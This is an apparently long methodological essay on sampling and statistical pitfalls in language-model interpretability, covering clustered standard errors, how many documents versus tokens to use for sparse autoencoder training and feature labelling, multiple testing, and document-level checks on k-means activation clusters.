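*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied why training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. One dataset had 195 rows, each with a prompt, a harmful answer and a harmless one, but only 75 distinct prompts, because many prompts appeared in two or three rows with different answers. Nadaf treated the prompt as the unit for most of the analysis.

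The main result from this dataset held up. Nadaf calculated how much the first step of training would shift the model's preference toward the harmful answers, both for insecure code and for the same code presented as educational material. The shift was larger for the insecure code, and the 95% confidence interval based on the 75 prompts excluded zero.

Nadaf also tested whether certain edits to the model had a selective effect, using each of the 195 rows as a separate observation. Nadaf had decided in advance to treat any effect within 0.4 standard deviations of zero as negligible. The interval ran from −0.33 to 0.14, which seemed to rule out a larger effect. If rows with the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the interval would be √(195/75), or about 1.6, times as wide, running from about −0.48 to 0.28, which extends past the limit. Nadaf therefore concluded only that the test had not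 detected an effect. Error bars that are too narrow can thus make researchers too confident in the absence of an effect as well as in its presence.

Grouping can also change the estimate itself. Nadaf calculated one comparison with each row counted equally and again with each prompt counted equally. The second result was about 3% smaller in magnitude because prompts with three rows no longer had more influence than prompts with two. Similarly, when documents differ in length, averaging over tokens gives long documents more weight, while averaging over documents treats them all equally. A researcher has to decide whether the claim is about the average token or the average document.

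Another of Nadaf's datasets contained 5,200 answers to only eight questions. The effective sample size can be larger than eight. With 650 answers per question and a ρ of 0.05, for example, it would be about 155. But the standard error would still have to be estimated from only eight groups, and the results would be weak evidence of how the model answers other questions.

Nadaf notes that resampling documents or prompts keeps the trained models fixed, so the interval shows how the result might change with other prompts but not with retrained models. For comparisons between separately trained models, Nadaf added an estimate of the variation between training runs. An interval for a probe's AUROC likewise leaves out the variation from retraining the probe if the analyst resamples only the test documents.

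Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *What Proves You Wrong*. They gave four language models 200 sets of related research papers and asked each model to propose an experiment for every set. A fifth model then compared each pair of proposals within a set, making six comparisons per set and 1,200 in total. The six comparisons in a set involve the same papers and the same four proposals. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the confidence intervals for the models' strength by 11% to 27%. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

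The conclusion held because the groups were small and the differences between the models were large. The top two models scored 1.26 (original interval 1.14 to 1.40) and 0.74 (0.62 to 0.87), and the intervals still did not overlap after widening by a quarter. A ranking with smaller gaps might not have held even under this modest correction.

### When grouping is unnecessary

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) sets out the econometric rule that the decision to correct standard errors for grouping depends on the design of the study, not on correlation alone. Researchers need to correct the standard error if they sampled groups from a larger population of groups or assigned a treatment to whole groups. Otherwise they should not correct it, even if doing so would change it a great deal.

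Abadie and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 groups. They assigned each person to treatment or control by the equivalent of a coin toss. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They then sampled 1% of the people at random. In one such sample, the standard error was 0.004 when they ignored the groups and 0.100 when they clustered by group. Over 10,000 samples, the intervals that ignored the groups were accurate, while the clustered ones were much too wide. The sample included people from all 100 groups, so there were no unseen groups where the effect might differ.

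The same example shows that an analyst cannot tell whether grouping affects the standard error by calculating ρ for the outcome. The correlation within groups was only 0.001 for both the residuals and the treatment, but grouping still changed the standard error because the effect of the treatment varied between groups. A researcher who boosts a feature to see how the model's output changes could face the same problem if the effect is positive in some documents and negative in others.

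Most claims in interpretability are meant to cover texts beyond the dataset, and the sampled texts are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Abadie and colleagues regard the usual clustered standard error as appropriate under these conditions. But some claims cover only a fixed collection, such as how often a feature is active in the ferry company's archive. If the researcher draws tokens at random from the entire archive, the naive standard error is correct. If the researcher runs the model on every token, there is no sampling error.

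The population also determines how large the groups should be. Economists commonly advise grouping at the highest level possible, but Abadie and colleagues argue that this can make standard errors needlessly large. The choice of grouping affected the results in Kotawala's (2026) *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, which tested whether MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, was large enough to reliably detect each of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten. Kotawala found that it was too small for four of the gaps when treating the questions as independent, and for six when grouping them by subject.

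Whether four or six is the better answer depends on the claim. If the ranking is meant to apply only to these 14 subjects, grouping by subject is unnecessary because the benchmark includes all of them. If it is meant to apply to academic subjects in general, grouping by subject is appropriate, but 14 groups are too few for a reliable standard error. Similarly, in a dataset of texts from several websites, grouping by document is enough for a claim about text from those websites, but a claim about other websites would require grouping by website and many more websites.

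### More documents or more tokens

Taking only one token from each document would make the tokens independent, but it would be wasteful if documents are expensive to collect. Suppose each further document costs c_d, for example to find it and have someone label it, and each further token costs c_t to store and analyze. A dataset of k documents with m tokens each then costs k(c_d + m × c_t). For a fixed budget B, the researcher can afford k = B / (c_d + m × c_t) documents. Substituting this into the variance of the mean gives:

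Var(mean) = (σ²/B) × (c_d + m × c_t) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. The term ρ × c_t × m grows with m, because money spent on tokens is not available for documents. The term (1 − ρ) × c_d / m shrinks, because each document provides more information. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of tokens per document:

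m* = √[ (c_d / c_t) × (1 − ρ) / ρ ]

If each document uses as much of the budget as 100 tokens and ρ is 0.05, m* is √(100 × 19), or about 44. The dataset of 200 documents with 500 tokens each would use a budget of 120,000 tokens. The same budget would cover 833 documents with 44 tokens each. That dataset has about 37,000 tokens, but its effective sample size is about 11,600, three times that of the original. The number of tokens per document doesn't have to be exactly 44, since the same budget would still give an effective sample size above 10,000 with either 20 or 100.

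When researchers run the model to get the activations, keeping only 44 of a letter's 500 positions saves storage and analysis but little computation, because each activation depends on all the tokens before it. Most of the computation for a letter should therefore be counted in c_d. Researchers should also spread the 44 positions over the whole letter, since consecutive tokens would usually be more alike than the average ρ suggests.

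The best number of tokens per document, m*, also differs between features, because each has its own ρ. If adding a document uses as much of the budget as adding 100 tokens, m* is about 99 for a feature with a ρ of 0.01, ten for one with a ρ of 0.5 and three for one with a ρ of 0.9. A researcher studying many features with the same dataset has to compromise, and features that persist throughout a document benefit most from additional documents.

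## Feature discovery from few documents

The formulas for standard errors apply to a feature that a researcher has already chosen, but researchers usually have to find features first. They train an SAE, label its features by reading the texts that activate them, and test which ones activate differently on two kinds of text. Too few documents can cause errors at every step, and a better standard error cannot correct all of them.

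### Properties missing from the sample

Suppose one document in 500 contains a Welsh passage that makes up 10% of the document's tokens. A researcher collects 10,000 tokens, either 500 from each of 20 documents or one from each of 10,000 documents. Either way, the sample contains two Welsh tokens on average.

The 20 documents contain no Welsh 96% of the time (0.998 to the power of 20). The rest of the time they contain about 50 Welsh tokens, nearly always from a single document. The 10,000 single tokens include no Welsh only 14% of the time (0.9998 to the power of 10,000), and any Welsh tokens they do include come from different documents. The table adds two intermediate designs, with tokens drawn at random positions.

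| Documents × tokens from each | Chance of no Welsh tokens | Average number of Welsh tokens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 500 | 96% | 51 |
| 200 × 50 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 27% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 × 1 | 14% | 2.3 |

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, give a formula for the chance that a feature is absent from a set of activations. If the activations are independent, the chance is (1 − p)^U, where p is the share of activations that have the feature and U is the number of activations. With p = 0.0002 and U = 10,000, the formula gives 14% for every row of the table. Koriagin and colleagues warn that real activations are correlated, so the formula is no guarantee. For the 20 documents, its estimate is 82 percentage points too low.

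The researcher needs about 1,500 documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one with Welsh, however many tokens each document provides. A sample of that size would be enough to detect the property but not to learn what its instances have in common, since on average only three of the documents would contain Welsh.

Some features appear to need a long context, so a researcher who keeps only one token per document should still run the model on the text before it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran an SAE with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text. When they cut the text into pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never became active. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% stayed inactive, even though there were a quarter as many pieces.

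The choice of texts made an even larger difference. When Paulo and colleagues kept the 256-token pieces but switched to the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, the share of inactive features fell from 15% to 1%. This is a direct measurement of how much a sample of fixed size can miss, whereas the Welsh example is purely a statistical argument.

### Training the autoencoder

Large SAE projects avoid the worst of this problem by using very many texts. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues ran a small language model on 40 million stretches of text from the Pile and took the activations of 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the resulting 10 billion activations and trained SAEs on just over 8 billion of them. A property found in one stretch in a million would still appear in about 40 of the original stretches.

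Bricken and colleagues also reported that using too many tokens from each text seemed to increase the number of dead features, which stop activating during training. They said that much of their training advice rested on intuition and anecdotal evidence, so this is an observation by experienced practitioners rather than the result of a controlled test.

Shuffling has remained common. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, cut documents to 1,024 tokens and shuffled the activations because correlated positions might reduce the diversity of the training data. Storing every activation takes a lot of disk space, so researchers usually shuffle a portion at a time. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a public collection of SAEs, reports shuffling about a million activations at once, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a buffer of the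 same size.

If each document has 1,000 tokens, a buffer of a million tokens holds about 1,000 documents. SAEs learn from one small batch of activations at a time. Without shuffling, a batch of 8,192 activations, the size Bricken and colleagues used, would come from eight or nine documents. With shuffling, it would include tokens from nearly all 1,000. Shuffling stops a few documents from dominating any one training step, but it doesn't add any documents to the dataset.

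Even the benefit to training may be modest. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) covers a method that trains an SAE partly to preserve the language model's predictions. The model has to process whole texts to make those predictions, so shuffling is impossible. One experiment compared batches of two 1,024-token texts with batches of 32, using 25 million tokens in total. The resulting SAEs showed only minor, insignificant differences on a standard set of tests. However, both runs started from an already trained SAE and used the same amount of text, so the experiment tested how documents are spread over batches, not how many are needed.

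Koriagin and colleagues tested how many different activations an SAE needs when the total amount of training stays the same. They trained SAEs on activations from Llama-3.1 8B and repeated the smaller sets up to 128 times. With a dictionary of 16,000 features and a total of 128 million training examples, the SAE explained 58% of the variance when it had one million different activations and 64% when it had 128 million. Eight million were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best result. In the longest runs, with 1.28 billion training examples, the smallest dictionary reached its plateau at 20 to 40 million different activations, and one with 128,000 features reached it at 160 to 320 million.

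Bricken and colleagues had advised against repeating data, but in these experiments repetition barely reduced explained variance once the set was large enough. However, repetition cannot supply a feature that the set lacks, and explained variance is a poor measure of rare features because a dictionary could miss a property that affects one token in 5,000 with hardly any effect on the average. The larger sets presumably also contained more documents, so we can't tell from these results whether the extra tokens or the extra documents helped.

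In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma-2-2B on a stream of web text and trained one SAE on 500 million activations. They trained others on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each portion of the stream (5, 25 or 50 million in total), then looked for the features of each in the SAE trained on all 500 million. A strict match required a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to both match those of a single feature in that SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

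For one type of SAE, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large SAE. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with features that would largely change with more training data.

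This experiment varied the number of tokens but left the number of documents almost unchanged. Even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens received about ten tokens from each 1,024-token stretch of text, while the one trained on 50 million received about 100. The results are direct evidence that additional tokens from the same texts can make features more reproducible, but they do not show what happens when the same number of tokens comes from fewer documents. Testing that would require varying the number of documents while holding the number of tokens constant.

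Some of the missing matches may also be unrelated to the amount of data. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on identical data from GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser definition of a match. Features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did, and they more often responded to fragments of words. Before attributing a missing match to the amount of data, a researcher should check how often features match when only the starting point differs.

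Claims about what an SAE would learn from few documents therefore still rest mostly on statistical argument. If all 50 Welsh tokens come from a letter about a ferry, a direction for that letter may reconstruct them as well as a direction for Welsh would, and nothing in the training objective favors the more general one. Some experimental support comes from earlier work, described by Bricken and colleagues, in which toy networks trained repeatedly on a small dataset memorized the examples instead of learning general features.

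Single documents might also influence feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary or another training run. An exploratory analysis posted online examined this with influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if a given document counted for more in training. It covered 50 pairs of features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and 1,000 documents from the Pile. In one pair, both features activated on the same double hyphens in the document estimated to push them together, and on different tokens in the document estimated to push them apart. But a test across the pairs did not support the general hypothesis. Influence functions are also approximations, and confirming the effect would require retraining the SAE without the documents in question.

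### Labels based on repeated texts

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the tokens on which it is most active and read the surrounding text, or have a language model read it. In the sample of 20 documents, the 20 strongest examples of a Welsh feature could all come from the ferry letter. The labels "Welsh", "ferries" and "complaints in Welsh" would then fit equally well. The examples would seem consistent, but they would not be independent evidence for a label because they all came from one document.

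A simple remedy is to limit how many examples come from each text. Bricken and colleagues built their displays from 100 million tokens, taking only ten from each stretch of text. One stretch could still fill a top-ten list, so a limit of one example per text is safer.

A limit per document does not help if the same text appears in several documents, as license terms and website menus often do. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) faced a similar problem when studying how features change when a prompt is reworded. Each prompt had five kinds of rewording with three versions of each, and some versions were identical. The analysis merged identical texts before averaging, and it kept a feature only if it responded to at least four of the five kinds, so multiple versions of one kind were not enough.

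In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) compared pairs of examples that activated the same feature and found that 3.7% shared a run of at least five tokens ending at the active one. Copied passages were therefore fairly rare in their data. But this check cannot detect two different passages from the same letter, so it cannot be used to estimate how many independent documents the examples come from.

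Examples from many documents can still mislead if the documents are all of one kind. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes this problem for neurons and other directions in BERT, an early language model. A neuron can seem to encode a single, simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to common datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences. More sentences from the same dataset would probably reinforce the false impression. For a claim about language in general, the relevant groups are the datasets, so a researcher should compare examples from several of them.

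A more recent paper, *From Input to Output* (2026), describes an SAE feature with 45 example texts stored on the website Neuronpedia, most of them centered on the word "the". When researchers fed the model short templates containing each word of its vocabulary in turn, the feature responded to Italian words for "in the", such as *nel* and *nella*, and to related forms in other languages. None of the 22 tokens found in the first round of this search appeared in the stored examples. Because the researchers wrote their own inputs, the search did not depend on which documents were in the collection.

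The ranking also narrows the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific but failed to describe many of the weaker ones. Labels based on a random sample of all the activating examples covered more cases but sometimes described the strongest ones less well. But if one long document contains most of the activating tokens, a random sample of tokens will come mostly from that document. To avoid this, the researcher has to sample documents first and then choose a token from each.

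Researchers also need to test a label on different documents from the ones they used to write it. If a label says "ferry complaints" and the test examples come from the same ferry letter that the label was based on, the label will pass. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by dividing Wikipedia articles into non-overlapping sets, with about 500,000 tokens for writing descriptions and another 500,000 for testing them.

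Tian and colleagues tested labels more stringently, using newly written texts instead of existing documents. They gave a language model 15 examples that activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and measured how often the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The new texts were not simply poor imitations, since human judges could not distinguish 79% of those that failed to activate the feature from real examples, compared with 83% of held-back real examples.

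These failures show that a feature can be narrower than its examples suggest, but not that a lack of documents caused the problem. Another possible cause is feature absorption, where a general feature stays inactive in some cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. The test also excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in a sample of 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Rare features, for which a shortage of documents matters most, were therefore the least likely to be tested.

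### Testing thousands of features

Researchers often search an SAE for features that differ between two kinds of text. Suppose the 20 documents are ten complaints and ten other letters, each 500 tokens long, and one complaint contains 50 tokens of Welsh. A feature is active only on those 50 tokens.

A token-level test compares 50 active tokens among the 5,000 from complaints with none among the 5,000 from other letters. If tokens were independent and the feature had nothing to do with complaints, each active token would be equally likely to come from either group. The p-value is the chance that all 50 would come from the same group, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A document-level test compares one complaint out of ten containing the feature with none of the other letters. If the feature had nothing to do with complaints, that one document would be equally likely to be a complaint or another letter,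 so the p-value is 1.

Correcting for the number of features tested does not solve the problem, because the correction only works if each p-value is valid. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, the Bonferroni correction lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.000003. In the token-level test, any feature that is active on at least 20 tokens of the Welsh letter and nowhere else still passes. The letter might have dozens of such features, for Welsh spelling, place names or the change from one language to another. All of them would count as significant differences between complaints and other letters, although they come from one unusual document.

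The document-level test also shows that the dataset is too small for this search. The strongest possible result is a feature active in all ten complaints and none of the other letters. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten documents out of 20, so the p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. This is above the corrected threshold, so no feature could pass, however closely it tracked complaints. With 11 documents of each kind, a perfect feature would just pass. A researcher with only 20 documents could instead choose a few features in advance and test only those.

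The Welsh letter is a constructed case, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often. The best direct evidence of the same error comes from biology, where Squair and colleagues found hundreds of false differences between genes when they tested individual cells instead of donors.

Several recent methods for comparing features already reduce each text to one value. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) averaged each feature over a prompt or the prompt's last few tokens, then tested whether the values ranked higher in one group of prompts than in the others. They corrected for the number of features and required a minimum difference. This first search was deliberately permissive, and a language model then screened the candidates and kept only 0.2% to 4.0% of them.

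*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) also uses one row per text. It compares each feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that is correlated with the other features in the same way but has no connection of its own to the label. The method selects features that predict the label better than their knockoffs, to limit the expected share of false discoveries. The standard guarantee of that limit requires independent rows, so it would not hold if the rows were tokens from shared documents.

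Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, took each feature's highest activation in a document, then compared the share of documents in which the feature was active between sets of documents. For a Welsh-language feature, a document with 50 Welsh tokens therefore counts the same as one with five. They used this method to compare chatbots' answers and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

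When researchers reduce each document to one value by taking a feature's maximum activation, longer documents tend to get higher values. A feature that is active on a random one in 1,000 tokens will appear in 39% of documents with 500 tokens and 86% of those with 2,000. If complaints are longer than other letters, such a feature will seem linked to complaining. Averaging over tokens avoids this but can dilute a feature that is active on only one or two important words. Researchers can also take the maximum over the same number of tokens from every document.

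Even a correct document-level test shows only that a feature differs between two collections, and the reason may be trivial. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that reason step by step with texts that do not. It used each feature's maximum activation in a text, so that repeated words would not count many times, and selected the 100 features with the largest differences. Inserting a few of the words most associated with each feature into texts without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the selected features across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets. Reasoning texts written separately still tend to share words such as "wait", so more documents would make the difference more certain without showing that the features represent reasoning.

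## Counting clusters of activations

Researchers can also look for structure without training an SAE by grouping tokens whose activations lie close together into activation clusters. Each token belongs to exactly one cluster, so the set of clusters looks like a list of the distinctions the model makes. A few long or repetitive documents can add clusters, split them, or make them look more common than they are.

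### How k-means makes the list

The best-known algorithm, k-means, works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses k, the number of activation clusters.
2. The algorithm picks k starting points, called centroids, for example k random activations.
3. It assigns every activation to the nearest centroid.
4. It moves each centroid to the average of its activations.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the assignments stop changing.

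Each round reduces the total squared distance between activations and their centroids, or leaves it the same:

total = Σ_i ‖a_i − c_z(i)‖²

Here a_i is the activation of token i, and c_z(i) is the centroid of its cluster. The sum has one term per token, so a document with 500 tokens contributes 500 terms. The algorithm does not use the column that records which document each token came from.

The researcher then reads the tokens closest to each centroid and writes a label, such as "place names". Readers tend to infer from the finished list how many kinds of thing the model distinguishes, how common each kind is, and how coherent it is.

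The number of kinds of activation would be doubtful even if all tokens were independent, because k-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests. Other algorithms don't take the number of clusters as an input, but the number they return depends on their settings. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) used a method that creates a new region whenever an activation is too far from all existing regions. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, five different distance thresholds gave between 226 and 18,674 regions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) compared methods for clustering chatbots' answers to open-ended prompts. Across the same 12 topics, one method found 4 to 23 clusters per topic and another found 20 to 52.

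### What a few documents can do to the list

Suppose the ferry letter includes a timetable with 100 departure times, whose activations are each 10 from the nearest centroid but only 2 from their own average. Giving them their own centroid reduces the total squared distance by 100 × (10² − 2²), or 9,600. A property that appears once in each of 50 letters, at the same distances, would reduce it by only 4,800. If only one more centroid is available, it goes to the departure times, although the other property occurs in 50 times as many letters.

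A long document can also split a general cluster of activations in two. Tokens from one text share an offset, especially in deeper layers, so the verbs in a long letter about ferries may lie closer to each other than to verbs elsewhere. The list of clusters may then contain both "verbs" and "verbs in boating texts". A repetitive document can also make a cluster look more common than it is. If the 100 departure times are in a dataset of 10,000 tokens, times of day seem to make up 1% of all text.

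In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) published a list of clusters long enough to look for these patterns. They took 60,000 token sequences from each of 13 parts of the Pile and found 510 clusters in the small model Pythia-14M. The sampling problem is the same even though they clustered susceptibilities rather than activations. Susceptibilities estimate how each of the model's attention heads would respond if a given token counted slightly more in the training data.

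One of the 13 parts consists of mathematics questions that a program generated from a few repetitive templates. It supplied one thirteenth of the sequences, but more than 100 of the 510 cluster descriptions mention it. The variable names q, z, v and h each have their own cluster. These clusters reflect real regularities in the training data, and the model responds to them, but the total of 510 depends heavily on the decision to include this source and give it the same weight as Wikipedia.

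Some entries look even narrower. Two clusters contain pieces of the name DSP16 in function calls, and several contain fragments of email addresses from the company Enron. The descriptions alone don't show whether those fragments come from thousands of emails or from a handful with very long address lists. There are also two clusters for "States" after "United" and two for "with" after "associated". These may be splits by type of text, but the descriptions alone don't show that either.

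### Why coherence does not reveal the problem

A 2026 experiment posted online applied k-means to activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used a language model to judge whether the clusters were coherent. The judge saw two sets of 20 snippets, one with the examples closest to a single centroid and the other with one example from each of 20 other clusters. It identified the single-centroid set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

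An activation cluster made entirely of tokens from the ferry letter would pass this test easily, because its snippets would all be about Moira and the ferry while the comparison snippets would come from unrelated texts. Each snippet showed up to 25 tokens on either side, so two examples less than 50 tokens apart would share some text. The experiment removed duplicate examples, but that would not remove different sentences from the same letter. A stricter test would take the comparison snippets from other positions in the same documents as the cluster's snippets.

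The same judge identified examples of SAE features only 79% of the time, but this doesn't show that k-means finds more coherent units. With 64 activation clusters, each cluster's 20 examples were the best of about 161,000 candidates on average, while an SAE feature had about 39 candidates, so its 20 examples included many weak ones.

Coherence scores based on word counts have a similar weakness. Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, ran k-means on token vectors and scored each activation cluster by whether its top words occur in the same documents. For each pair of words, the score is essentially:

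log [ (documents containing both words) / (documents containing the first word) ]

If two words occur only in the ferry letter, both counts are 1 and the score is log 1 = 0, the highest possible value. Thompson and Mimno reduced this risk by removing words found in fewer than five documents. They also calculated a second score from a separate collection of newspaper articles. Activation clusters from GPT-2's final layer did fairly well on the first score and poorly on the second. These clusters mostly repeated the general vocabulary of the collection, so a single document was not the cause, but the score calculated from the same texts still did not reveal the problem.

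Topic models are an older method that sorts the words of a collection into topics. WE1S's *TMO Guide (9)* (2021), a manual for these models, includes a separate measure for words that occur many times in few documents. According to the guide, this measure does not correlate well with coherence, because such words may still be relevant to the topic. Coherence and breadth across documents therefore need separate checks.

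### How three studies sampled their tokens

The table compares the two 2026 studies with *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which used HDBSCAN. This algorithm finds dense regions and can leave scattered points unassigned.

| Study | Model | Sampling | Clusters | Check of coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* | GPT-2 small | 6 positions from each sequence of 1,024 tokens | Number set by HDBSCAN | Reading examples |
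| k-means experiment posted online | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50,000 documents, about 20 tokens from each for fitting | 2,048 | Language model as judge |
| Gordon and colleagues | Pythia-14M | 60,000 sequences from each of 13 sources | 510 | 30 examples from each of 12 clusters |

The 2022 study sampled evenly spaced positions in each sequence and skipped the first 100, so neighboring samples were about 150 tokens apart. A sequence could therefore contribute at most six points to any cluster. Most clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as DNA strings or particular emotional states. The study argues that any sufficiently small region of activation space should have a single meaning, whichever algorithm finds it. If that is right, a cluster has a single meaning because its points are close together, and this gives little information about how many texts share the property.

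The Qwen experiment cut every document to 512 tokens and dropped shorter ones, so all documents had equal weight. It collected nearly 25 million activations and fitted 2,048 centroids on a random sample of one million. The average activation cluster had about 490 activations from the sample, while a typical document supplied only 20 to the whole sample. One document could hardly create a cluster of average size, although it could create a small one. Passages that recur in many documents, such as license terms, could create a large one.

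One of its activation clusters contained the word "in" in medical contexts, separately from "in" after a verb or at the start of a sentence. The examples in this topic-based cluster probably come from many documents, because the Pile includes two large medical collections, but confirming this would require counting the documents.

Gordon and colleagues counted sequences and did not state how many documents they came from. Their algorithm accepted any cluster with at least 20 members, so a single document could have supplied a whole cluster if enough of its sequences were in the sample. They checked 12 clusters. In seven, more than 90% of the examples matched the cluster's theme, and in only one did fewer than 75% match.

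The printed examples show how little we can infer from this about the number of sources. One cluster contains 183 closing brackets of HTML tags, and 29 of its 30 printed examples fit that theme. At least three of the 30 come from file listings of the same software library, TLC. If the examples are representative, about a tenth of the cluster comes from that library.

Gordon and colleagues also tested whether their clusters held together in five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters did and random sets of sequences did not, which is good evidence that the clusters are not specific to one small model. But the test used the same sequences each time, so it cannot show whether other documents would produce the same clusters. When the researchers ran the algorithm on the larger models from scratch, it found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that noisier distances and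 responses to more patterns may blur the clusters together, so a lower count does not mean that a model distinguishes less.

About half of the 510 clusters matched an SAE feature in a related model. The SAE was trained separately, so this is a partly independent check. However, the same SAE feature is listed as the match for at least five clusters, including pieces of DSP16, an Enron address and the word "Let" in mathematics questions. A match therefore does not show that a cluster is a distinct kind.

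All three studies describe their clusters with example texts and labels, and Gordon and colleagues also give sizes for some of them. None of the studies reports how many documents the activations in each cluster came from.

### Checks that count documents

The simplest check is to count the distinct documents in each activation cluster. This can mislead when one document supplies nearly all the tokens and others supply one each. Document entropy accounts for the proportions:

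H = −Σ_d p_d × ln(p_d)

Here p_d is the share of the activation cluster's tokens that come from document d. Thompson and Mimno used the same formula with words in place of documents, and WE1S describes the document version for topics. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of documents. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* explains the same quantity for metaphors in chatbots' answers, where an effective number of 3 means the metaphors are as diverse as three equally common ones.

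The table below gives an invented example with four activation clusters. The ferry letter has 60 tokens, including part of its timetable, and the other four letters have 20 each.

| Activation cluster | Ferry | Rowing boat | Toaster | Kettle | Parcel | Total tokens | Distinct documents | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Times of day | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 2 | 1.2 |
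| Boat words | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Other words | 9 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 64 | 5 | 4.8 |

For times of day, the shares are 27/28 and 1/28, so H is 0.154 and the effective number is 1.2. Boat words also come from two letters, but more evenly, so their effective number is 2.0. Punctuation is spread across all five letters in proportion to their length, but its effective number is only 4.4 because the ferry letter is longer than the others. An analyst should therefore compare each activation cluster's effective number with 4.4, not 5.

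Times of day make up 20% of the tokens (28 of 140), 10% if each letter counts equally, and about 1% if the analyst leaves out the ferry letter. An error bar for the frequency should be computed by resampling whole letters.

A low effective number does not always indicate a problem. WE1S compares two topics of about the same size from Wikipedia. One contains words such as "list" and "links" and appears to a small degree in many articles, while the other is about team sports and is concentrated in fewer. The sports topic has lower entropy but is more meaningful. Low entropy can also result from texts in another language or a file included by accident, so the analyst has to look at the documents.

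Another check is to see whether other documents produce the same activation clusters:

1. Divide the documents at random into two halves, after setting some aside for testing.
2. Run k-means separately on each half.
3. Assign every test token to its nearest centroid in both results.
4. Measure how well the two sets of assignments agree.

A common measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index:

ARI = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

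The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how much two clusterings agree, corrected for chance. Agreement is the share of token pairs that both clusterings treat the same way, either putting the two tokens together or keeping them apart. The correction is essential because two random assignments to 2,048 equal-sized activation clusters would agree on 99.9% of pairs. An ARI of 1 means the clusterings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance.

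The ARI describes the whole list of activation clusters, so the analyst also needs a measure for individual ones. The analyst can divide the number of test tokens that two activation clusters share by the number that belong to at least one of them. If one has 300 test tokens, the other has 250 and they share 200, the overlap is 200/350, or 0.57. An activation cluster that depends on the ferry timetable would have no good match in the half without the ferry letter. As with SAEs, some of the disagreement comes from random starting points, so the analyst should also run k-means twice on the same half for comparison.

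Volk and Stepanov, in *Resampling methods for document clustering*, give a reason to expect differences between halves. They clustered whole news stories instead of tokens and found that clustering quality varied between random subsets, even when each subset had the same number of stories from every category, so they averaged over 50 subsets.

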